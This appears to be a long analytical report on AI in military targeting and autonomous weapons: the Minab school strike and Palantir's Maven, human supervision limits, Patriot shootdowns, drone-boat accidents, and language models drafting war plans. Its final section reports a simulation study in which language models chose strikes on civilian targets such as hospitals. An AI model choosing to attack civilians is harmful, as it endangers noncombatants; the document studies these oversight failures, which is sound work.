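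Staff entered the site into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended it as one of the first day's targets. The proposal then went through further stages, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. As with the report on the Chinese ship's cargo, extra reviewers add little protection when they all rely on the same source.

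US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The New Indian Express reports that staff had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

Two other checks might have helped. Target vetting is an optional procedure for confirming the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. The other check was a review by a civilian-harm team, which maps the civilian surroundings of a target and looks for less dangerous ways to strike it. Secretary Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per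 cent across the department, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials said such a review had become routine but was not mandatory, and it might not have raised doubts about the school.

The age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the walls and playground markings had appeared. Reviewers may have missed visible signs of a school because the entry led them to expect a military site. The images might also have been too coarse, or nobody may have looked at them closely. Only the investigation could establish which of these happened, and it has not been published.

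### Whether people or software were at fault

In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributed the strike to human error, though many commentators had blamed AI within days of it. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said that Minab was a deliberate target, meaning one that staff choose in advance from a list built up over years. People had overlooked small changes in satellite images and public information about the school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings, or had failed to enter this information in the database. On this view, software that searched the internet or compared old and new images could have prevented the disaster.

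Defense One (2026) instead argued that the strike showed Maven moving the targeting process faster than people can validate its steps. Lawfare blamed the Defense Department for how it conducts strikes, rather than the use of AI.

Bloomberg's September account supports parts of each. The original error was a stale entry that people had failed to correct, and it existed whether or not anyone used Maven. But officials in the investigation said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

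Palantir may be right about its software, and the investigators may be right about the people using it. If Palantir leaves it to reviewers to check the age of the intelligence, and the reviewers believe that Maven checks it, then nobody does. A program can therefore lower d even when it works exactly as its contract requires.

Nobody has shown what would have happened without Maven. A slower staff might have found the school, or it might have carried the same entry onto a paper list, as earlier staffs did with other bad entries. The speed probably made the error harder to catch, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell how much harder.

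Retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is probably true, but it does not settle the dispute, because all of these accounts are compatible with a person having approved the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's findings until after the midterm elections at the earliest, although the investigation had been nearly complete for months.

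### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm from military action, tried to look at a larger number of cases. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, explains that the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition models at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book. Airwars compared the alleged US strikes it had recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results:

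| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The last row shows a rise from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With groups this small, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, even if the underlying risk had not changed.

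Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Around the same time, his administration loosened the rule for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths even without AI.

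The comparison also can't identify which of the 153 strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The Intercept, which published the study with Airwars, says that establishing the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon would have to release a record of AI use for each strike.

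The study is still a useful test of the claim that AI makes war safer for civilians. If Maven sharply reduced mistakes in Somalia, the benefit was too small to outweigh the other changes. The figures would also fit a system that made each strike slightly more accurate but helped make many more strikes possible. If software halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, wrong strikes rise by 50 per cent.

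### Mistaken strikes without AI

People made grave targeting errors long before Maven. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after US personnel misidentified them. On 2 February 2024, a US strike killed a young man, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the mistake, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI at any point in the targeting.

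In these cases, as at Minab, someone formed a belief about who or what was at a location, and the people who came later worked from it. Automation bias is one reason people fail to question a conclusion, but they can defer to a colleague's report or an official database in the same way. A force that stopped using Maven would carry out fewer strikes per day but would still have this problem.

To compare targeting with and without AI fairly, armed forces would need the rate of wrong strikes for each under similar conditions, but no public source provides these rates. The cases above show only that targeting has gone wrong both with and without AI.

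### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also brought more open-source information into targeting and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

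These changes address the failure in Minab because they give reviewers information from outside the database. A business listing or a current photograph can show that an entry is out of date. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. Nobody has published how many wrong targets they miss.

Suppose the new flags catch 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the running example. If reviewers still catch 30 per cent of the other 40, the total is 72. If they relax because an unflagged target now looks safe, and catch only 10 per cent, the total is 64, which is still more than double the 30 caught without flags. Some staff already trusted Maven to flag stale intelligence when it had no such function, so Central Command should expect some relaxation and tell reviewers plainly what the flags do not cover.

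False alarms also take time. If the software also flags 5 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations, reviewers have 105 flagged cases. Spending an hour on each would use 105 of the 120 hours available to ten reviewers, leaving about one minute for each unflagged recommendation. More reviewers could avoid this, and the civilian-harm teams were the obvious place for them. Central Command's team lost nine posts, and the symposium on reducing civilian harm that the command held in October doesn't replace them.

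Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. An analyst who finds a wrong entry has to get it changed in that database, or the same error can return in the next plan. Connecting the systems would have shown the 2019 note to the people choosing targets. That would take ordinary software and money, as would a written rule that someone must check every fixed site against recent imagery in, say, the 90 days before it goes forward for approval. Such a rule would have forced somebody to look at Minab again, though they might still not have recognised a school.

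### Training reviewers together with the system

Reviewers can learn where a system tends to fail. General lessons about AI are probably not enough, since reliance on AI varied with knowledge of it in Horowitz and Kahn's study. An analyst learns more by judging a few hundred of the system's past outputs and seeing the right answer after each one. An analyst who knows that the software often mistakes farm machinery for launchers can spend more time on launcher identifications and less on classes the software handles well.

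In joint human–machine learning, reviewers learn from the system's errors, and developers use the reviewers' corrections to retrain the system. Shanahan told Albergotti that finding the right balance between people and machines will be crucial to future training. Joint learning fits the evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues, since a person and a machine together can outperform either alone only if each takes the lead in the cases it handles better.

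Retraining the software on every approved recommendation as if it were correct would teach it the mistakes that its reviewers miss. If reviewers approve everything except the 30 errors they catch, 70 of the 970 approvals are wrong, or about 7 per cent. Developers therefore need cases in which someone has established the truth separately. After a strike this can be slow or disputed, as at Barisha, where the US military still rejects the survivor's account.

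Because an update can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones, reviewers also need a fresh set of worked examples with each new model.

### Planted errors and enforced delay

Armed forces could measure d directly by planting errors. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and supervisors record whether the screeners notice. A targeting staff could place recommendations it knows are wrong among the real ones and count how many its reviewers stop. If they catch 30 out of 100, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 21 and 39 per cent.

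Planting errors also makes reviewers expect to find some, and Wolfe's experiment suggests that this would help them notice real ones. The staff must have a reliable way to withdraw every planted target before it reaches a weapon, so exercises are a safer place to begin than live operations. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, because obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. A fair test would include an old database entry for a building that has since become a clinic, where reviewers could find the contradicting evidence only by looking beyond the file. The organisers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so the measured rate is a poor guide to how often reviewers catch other kinds.

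Another remedy is to slow the reviewer down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people wait for the AI's recommendation, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. In an experiment where 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, people using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who received the recommendation and an explanation immediately. They still followed it too often, and they tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. Choosing ingredients is very different from choosing targets, but asking an analyst to classify an image before the software's label appears is easy to try and keeps the label from influencing the first answer.

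A delay that only disables the approval button for ten minutes helps much less. If reviewers must spend those minutes on the case, 1,000 recommendations take 167 hours, more than the 120 hours that ten reviewers have. If they can do other things meanwhile, the delay takes no staff time but adds no scrutiny. It helps when someone uses it to get new evidence, for example by obtaining a fresh image or calling a person who knows the area.

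Waiting can also be dangerous when the target is a launcher about to fire. But Minab was a fixed site that had been in the database for years, so staff could have checked it long before the war without delaying any strikes.

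## Supervising systems that act unless a person stops them

A supervisor on the loop oversees a system that acts unless somebody stops it, so the supervisor has to find any error in time to intervene. When a system needs approval before it acts, a reviewer who has doubts can wait.

### How much time a supervisor needs

To prevent harm, a supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and transmit an order that takes effect. This works only if

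time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time to irreversible harm

The time to irreversible harm runs from the first sign of the error to the moment when nobody can prevent the damage.

Suppose an attack drone is flying towards a bus that its software has classified as a military lorry. The drone is 600 metres away and flies at 30 metres a second, so it will hit the bus in 20 seconds. The supervisor takes 8 seconds to notice the mistake, 10 to understand it, and 4 to decide and send the order. The order arrives after 22 seconds, two seconds too late, even though the supervisor was paying attention throughout. For the order to arrive in time, the first sign of the mistake would have to appear while the drone was more than 660 metres away.

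The supervisor often has less time than this to intervene. If the camera doesn't show that the vehicle is a bus until the drone is 300 metres away, 10 seconds remain. If the drone also needs 60 metres to turn away, the supervisor has 8 seconds.

Meeting the condition on average isn't enough either. If the supervisor's total time follows a bell curve with a mean of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the order misses the 20-second window 31 per cent of the time. To be late only once in 100 cases, the supervisor would need a window of about 27 seconds, which means the drone would have to start about 820 metres away.

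In November 2013 a US Navy target drone with a malfunctioning control system crashed into the warship Chancellorsville off California, injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. People on the ship and ashore were in a position to respond. According to Claims Journal (2014), the Navy's report faulted the captain and three of the crew for not doing enough to stop the drone, and found that the control tower ashore was slow to react.

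### Several systems and long shifts

Armed forces want one person to supervise many drones because that is how autonomy saves staff. If a supervisor checks ten screens in turn for two seconds each, a problem that appears on one just after the supervisor looks away goes unseen for 18 seconds. Understanding the problem and acting on it take another 14 seconds, for a total of 32.

An alarm would shorten the wait, but it has to come from a separate sensor or program, because software that has misclassified a bus as a lorry with high confidence won't raise one.

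Stopping an attack can take longer when two drones go wrong at once. If the supervisor notices both problems within 8 seconds and needs 14 seconds for each, the second order goes out after 36 seconds. Drones running the same model are especially likely to go wrong together. A single command that stops every drone avoids making one wait for another, but it also stops the correct attacks.

gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue* describes a test in which the manufacturer Saronic ran eight of its drone boats more than 70 nautical miles offshore for several days, partly without communications. The company said the boats stayed on station and managed their own fuel and power. That is useful evidence about the boats' endurance, but not about how quickly a person could have stopped one. While communications were cut, nobody could have.

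Long shifts make supervisors slower to notice a problem, which is the first step in stopping a system. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Supervisors of a reliable weapon may wait weeks rather than minutes for something to report.

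Sometimes the monitoring itself is inadequate. After an uncrewed government research vessel collided with a recreational boat on Lake Erie, US accident investigators found that the vessel was hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*).

### Terminal guidance after the link fails

Jamming can slow every step. Poor video makes an error harder to notice and understand, and if jamming blocks the abort order, the condition fails however alert the supervisor is.

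In Ukraine, jamming has pushed drone makers towards terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of an attack. A pilot flies the drone by video, picks a target and locks on to it. The software then follows the selected patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it. The radio link often fails at about this point, because jammers are near the target and the ground blocks the signal as the drone descends.

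Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimates in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, which explains why armed forces want it. But her figures don't come from a controlled trial, and they don't show how often drones hit the wrong thing. Matviyuk gives a lower figure, saying that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets, though he may have meant a different step.

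If the pilot locks on at 500 metres and the drone flies at 30 metres a second, the last 17 seconds may pass without human control. In that time, a civilian car could pull up beside the target, or the software could start following the car instead. A person still chose the target, and nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight either, though a shell can't switch to another object as the drone can. People lose much more control when software also chooses the target after the link has failed, because no person has judged that target.

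Some drones trail a thin optical fibre instead of using radio. Jammers can't affect the fibre, so unless it breaks, the pilot keeps the video feed and can turn the drone away until the last moments before impact.

### The drone boat that capsized a tug

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed US Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

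The Navy's preliminary finding was that an "inadvertent command" to the vessel had turned on its engine. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy did not answer whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, cites one person with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The same person gave this explanation for a second accident a few weeks later, in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck.

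So the incident is not known to be a case of a learned system misjudging its surroundings. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, which calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons, Hehir (2026) writes that the boat escaped human control for three minutes. However, the Navy's statement to DefenseScoop doesn't give a duration.

A supervisor probably had little chance of intervening in time here. If a boat 20 metres behind another starts gaining on it at 5 metres a second, it catches up in 4 seconds, which is less time than the hypothetical supervisor needs just to notice. People also had no reason to expect a vessel under tow to start its engine. A physical switch that cuts power to the engine during towing would remove the need to react.

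### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system works from written rules, and its record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how supervision can fail even when a crew has enough time. On 23 March a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. A US F-16 pilot later fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft, but hurt nobody. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

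The British Ministry of Defence explained the first case in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself to friendly forces had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

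The crew had a minute to stop the shot, nearly three times as long as the 22 seconds in the drone example, but they saw too little evidence that contradicted the label.

In the F/A-18 case, the software reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers to be ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

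The *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005), written for the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating rules suited heavy missile attacks and that crews had learned to trust the software. But in this campaign Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A classifier that mistook only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile would have produced 41 false missiles, compared with nine real ones. The task force recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement.

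Short deadlines, rare targets and automation bias can keep supervisors of any automated weapon from catching its errors. Learned systems add another difficulty, because nobody can inspect them to find out where they become unreliable. After the Tornado's loss, engineers could look up the weapon's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, work out which friendly flight paths met them, and tighten the criteria or warn the crews. A learned classifier has no such list of criteria, so engineers can warn its supervisors only about failures that tests have revealed.

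This difference has limits. Readable criteria didn't save the Tornado crew, because nobody had tightened them before the war. A learned classifier might also distinguish aircraft from missiles better than a broad written rule.

### When two automated forces meet

Suppose two hostile navies patrol a strait with armed drone boats. One side's boats approach any vessel that turns towards them. The other side's boats turn towards any vessel that approaches. Both sides' boats fire at any armed vessel that comes within 500 metres. One small turn can start a sequence that ends in shooting, even though every boat follows its instructions. If each boat reacts within a second, the two sides can exchange 22 moves before either supervisor's order takes effect.

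Neither navy could find this problem in testing, because neither has the other's software. Stopping the boats is also harder than stopping a single drone, because a supervisor who halts one side's boats leaves them exposed to the other side's.

Financial markets had a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down steeply within minutes. An important futures contract stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices then recovered. Hostile navies have no exchange that can pause both sides' systems. They could agree on distances or warning signals in advance, but each would have to trust that the other's software followed the agreement.

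There is little evidence for military escalation of this kind. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, ran a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge, another project in Hegseth's January strategy, is meant to develop "novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities". The strategy memorandum gives no examples, but Breaking Defense suggests that the project might include AI that coordinates defence against missiles and drone swarms faster than humans could.

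### Why missile defence is different

An anti-ship missile that flies just above the water at 300 metres a second and appears 25 kilometres away reaches a ship in 83 seconds. An officer who takes 8 seconds to notice it and 14 to approve an interception uses about a quarter of that time. A missile three times as fast arrives in 28 seconds, which leaves the interceptor about 6. If eight of the slower missiles appear together, and the officer notices them all in 8 seconds but takes 14 to approve each interception, the last approval comes after 120 seconds, 37 seconds after the missiles have hit.

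Waiting for approval can mean that the defence comes too late to save the crew. This is the best argument for on-the-loop control. It is stronger at sea, away from air routes, because few friendly or civilian objects there look like an incoming missile and a mistaken shot will usually only waste an interceptor.

Human approval under such pressure is also less reliable than it sounds. In July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's system correctly recorded that it was climbing.

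A commander can still exercise judgement earlier by choosing when to switch on automatic mode. Automatic mode makes sense when a large raid is likely and friendly aircraft have left the area. It puts many more friendly crews at risk when there are thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, as in 2003.

### Limits on area, duration and target type

Operating limits reduce the number of chances to make a mistake, so they work even when supervisors are slow. Suppose a drone's software mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, and the drone encounters 20 of them an hour. It would make an average of 4.8 mistakes in a full day of searching, 0.2 in an hour and about 0.03 in ten minutes. Hehir's call for strict limits on where, when and how armed forces use these systems therefore has a sound statistical basis.

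The limits differ in how reliable they are under attack. A time limit needs only a clock, but an area limit needs an accurate position, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals. Limiting a drone to tanks helps little if the learned classifier decides what a tank is, because the limit is meant to guard against that classifier's errors. A limit to objects that fly at missile speed is easier to check because it uses a physical measurement, although the Patriot cases show that a system can combine several such measurements and still mislabel an object.

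Limiting the system to a small area also lets a unit test it there before using it, which reduces the risk from distribution shift. A cap on the number of attacks keeps a repeated error from spreading. But enemy forces can move out of the area or wait for the time limit to expire.

### Aborting by default

A weapon can also break off its attack if it loses its link or receives no confirmation by a certain point. In the bus example, with a cut-off at 100 metres, the drone would turn away at that distance unless the supervisor had confirmed the target. If the supervisor was too slow, the force would lose the attack but the passengers would survive. This effectively puts the person back in the loop for the final step.

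Aborting by default also gives the enemy a way to defeat the weapon. If losing the link always ends the attack, a jammer protects every target near it. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this problem in Ukraine. In missile defence, aborting by default lets the incoming missile through. The rule works much better for a drone attacking a parked lorry, because the force can usually try again.

A weapon can still be dangerous after an attack is broken off. In March 2026 an armed US-made drone boat washed up on a Turkish beach, still operational and carrying its warhead, and the Turkish navy towed it out to sea and blew it up. It was the fifth out-of-control drone boat on Turkish shores since September 2025, according to Yaylali (2026), in *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey*. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone boat entered the Romanian port of Constanta and exploded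 after the authorities had evacuated the area. Romanian authorities said jamming at sea had cut its communications, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026).

An abort rule therefore has to cover what the system does after it aborts. A flying drone might return to base or crash in an empty field, while a boat might disarm its warhead and transmit its position. Ukraine's warning that it had lost control of the boat gave Romania some notice, but a force fighting in secret might not want to give such a warning.

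### Control through design and monitoring

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute overrides are the least reliable way to correct a system in combat, and that people exercise their most important control when they design it.

In Santoro's main example, soldiers know only that a threat is associated with a white van, and they judge each van by its movements, timing and surroundings. He argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect a stressed operator to do better. He adds that any system must trade missed threats against harm to innocent people, and he wants leaders to settle this balance beforehand through doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would still watch the system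 for patterns of failure, but they would not second-guess individual decisions.

He is right about the balance. Somebody has to set the threshold, and an operator with 20 seconds is poorly placed to do it. His argument against overrides is weaker because it assumes the operator has no more information than the system. A soldier may have just heard on the radio that a family is leaving the village in a white van. Engineers can't include that cue unless the system receives the message and can interpret it.

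People sometimes do better in new situations, too. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a computer warning of US missiles was false. Petrov later said he would have expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. He used knowledge the warning system lacked. But he had minutes to think, so his case doesn't show that a person could do the same in 20 seconds.

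Supervisors who monitor a system for patterns of error can detect one only after several errors. Suppose a system attacks a wrong target in 2 per cent of engagements during tests, but in 10 per cent in a new region. If supervisors halt it after two wrong attacks, they have a 61 per cent chance of halting it within the first 20 engagements. The same rule has about a 6 per cent chance of halting a system that still performs as it did in tests over the same number of engagements. Supervisors would also have to find out quickly what each attack had hit, which is often impossible in war.

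Supervisors can monitor the pace of attacks more easily than they can judge whether each attack is correct. If a system that should attack about three times an hour attacks three times in a minute, a supervisor can halt it without knowing whether any of the attacks was wrong. But someone must act on the warning. In 2003, the coalition had ten days to act on the first fatal Patriot shootdown before the second occurred.

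Design and monitoring are the better main safeguard where events move too fast for any supervisor to intervene, as in missile defence. They also depend more on testing, which has gaps. Where the operator has time and another source of information, giving up the override would remove a useful check.

### The remit of the Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to have "service-like authorities" and is meant to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the US forces. An interim team called Project Agincourt is to prepare the command, with a target date of 1 October 2027.

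Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's summary of the founding memorandum, says the command "remains a concept". The office leading the preparations is to plan the command, recommend investments, coordinate staffing with the services and develop a purchasing process with rapid testing and fielding. So far the plan is mainly about supplying autonomous weapons, and none of these tasks concerns how a supervisor stops a system in use.

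The future of the Pentagon's planned autonomous command, AUTOWARCOM, is uncertain. The president can create a command under existing law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and its wider budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that an internal memo in early December set milestones, including choosing a commander for nomination by early January, but that support in Congress looked tenuous.

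A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational testing. The command could measure how long supervisors take to stop each system and refuse to field any that leaves them too little time. But it would also be responsible for fielding these systems quickly, so it would have a reason to accept an optimistic estimate of how fast supervisors react.

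## Language models that draft plans and advise in a crisis

A commander choosing between plans usually has far longer to think than a supervisor watching a drone attack. Armed forces now want language models to help write those plans, which means the software can influence the decision before the commander has anything to approve.

### From reports to courses of action

In March 2025, the Pentagon awarded a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft the contract for Thunderforge, a planning system. It is meant to take in large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and try out courses of action in automated wargames (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe are to be its first users.

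Suppose a hostile navy is blocking a port. A staff officer gives a language model the latest intelligence reports, a list of available ships and aircraft, and the orders from higher headquarters, and asks for three ways to reopen the port. The model receives all this as one long text and writes its answer piece by piece, so the wording of the first option affects the second and third. Other software may then check distances and fuel. The commander sees three titled options, each with its advantages and risks listed, and perhaps a recommendation.

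Before the model answers, the staff officer has decided which reports to include and what to ask. If the officer asks for ways to reopen the port, the model is unlikely to answer that the fleet should wait.

### Options that never reach the commander

The commander can reject all three options, but can't consider a fourth that nobody wrote down. Suppose the fourth is to have a neutral country escort merchant ships into the port, and the model includes it in 2 per cent of the plans it writes. If the model writes ten plans independently, there is an 82 per cent chance that none includes the escort. With 100 plans, the chance is still 13 per cent.

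Human staffs can also settle on options too early. On 16 October 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers mostly discussed air strikes. They developed the case for a naval blockade over the following days, and Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. If he had chosen on the first day, a person would still have made the decision, but probably without giving a blockade much thought.

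The first option also influences how people judge the rest. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. A plan is more complicated than a percentage, but an opening proposal of 40 strikes could similarly make 20 look restrained.

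Drinkall introduces the term "meaningful human deliberation" for what a commander needs in this position. It means critically assessing and comparing the machine's courses of action, with enough time and knowledge of the system's limitations to reach a considered judgement. He treats it as a precondition for meaningful human control, in which a person's judgement, not just their presence, shapes the outcome. He argues that automation bias, persuasive explanations and shorter deadlines all threaten this deliberation, even when a person formally approves every plan.

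This standard demands more than a signature, but it covers only the options the machine has produced. A commander could spend a day comparing three strike plans and satisfy the definition without asking whether to strike at all. A better definition would also require that people can add options and change the question.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared machine-generated courses of action with human ones in a series of experiments called DASH. The task in the second experiment, in 2025, was to plan how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the software's plans would not have worked. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, gives results for the third experiment, in which seven teams supplied tools.

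| | Human staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: plans produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| Third experiment: time taken | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Third experiment: plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best system |

The last row favours the software because it compares the best of several systems with the typical human result. Even so, the gap is large, and Breaking Defense reports that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the human planners. The human figure also suggests that staff work is not a safe standard. If each human plan has a 48 per cent chance of being workable and the chances are independent, a set of three will contain no workable plan 14 per cent of the time.

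Results from the second experiment were less impressive. The software was about as accurate as people, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Major General Robert Claude's cautious account of the results at a conference with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release.

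Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each of one company's solutions would need more than 100 hours. In practice, software would have to choose the few that the officer sees, and the officer would miss a good plan ranked fiftieth.

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that the tools are "not perfect" but that teams of people and machines will outperform either alone. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, however, such teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the machine alone. The Air Force held a larger experiment in May 2026. Early results again showed faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way in July (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). In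 another event, described in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, a Space Force member led the crew and researchers collected data on workload. No newer figures on the quality of the plans appear to be public.

The official accounts don't identify the DASH tools as language models. The tasks also suit software unusually well, because a program can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target. It can't check in the same way whether the attack is wise or how the enemy will respond. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model would advise in a crisis.

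### Strikes on civilian targets in simulated wars

Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through simulated air wars to find out what kinds of attack language models choose. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, which can serve both military and civilian purposes. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

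| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Average strikes on civilian targets | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Each simulation allowed at most 252 actions (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns), and even LLaMA-3.1 used only about 1.4 per cent of them to attack civilian targets. Still, most of its simulations included at least one such attack. The region made little difference. The gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically clear, but the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance.

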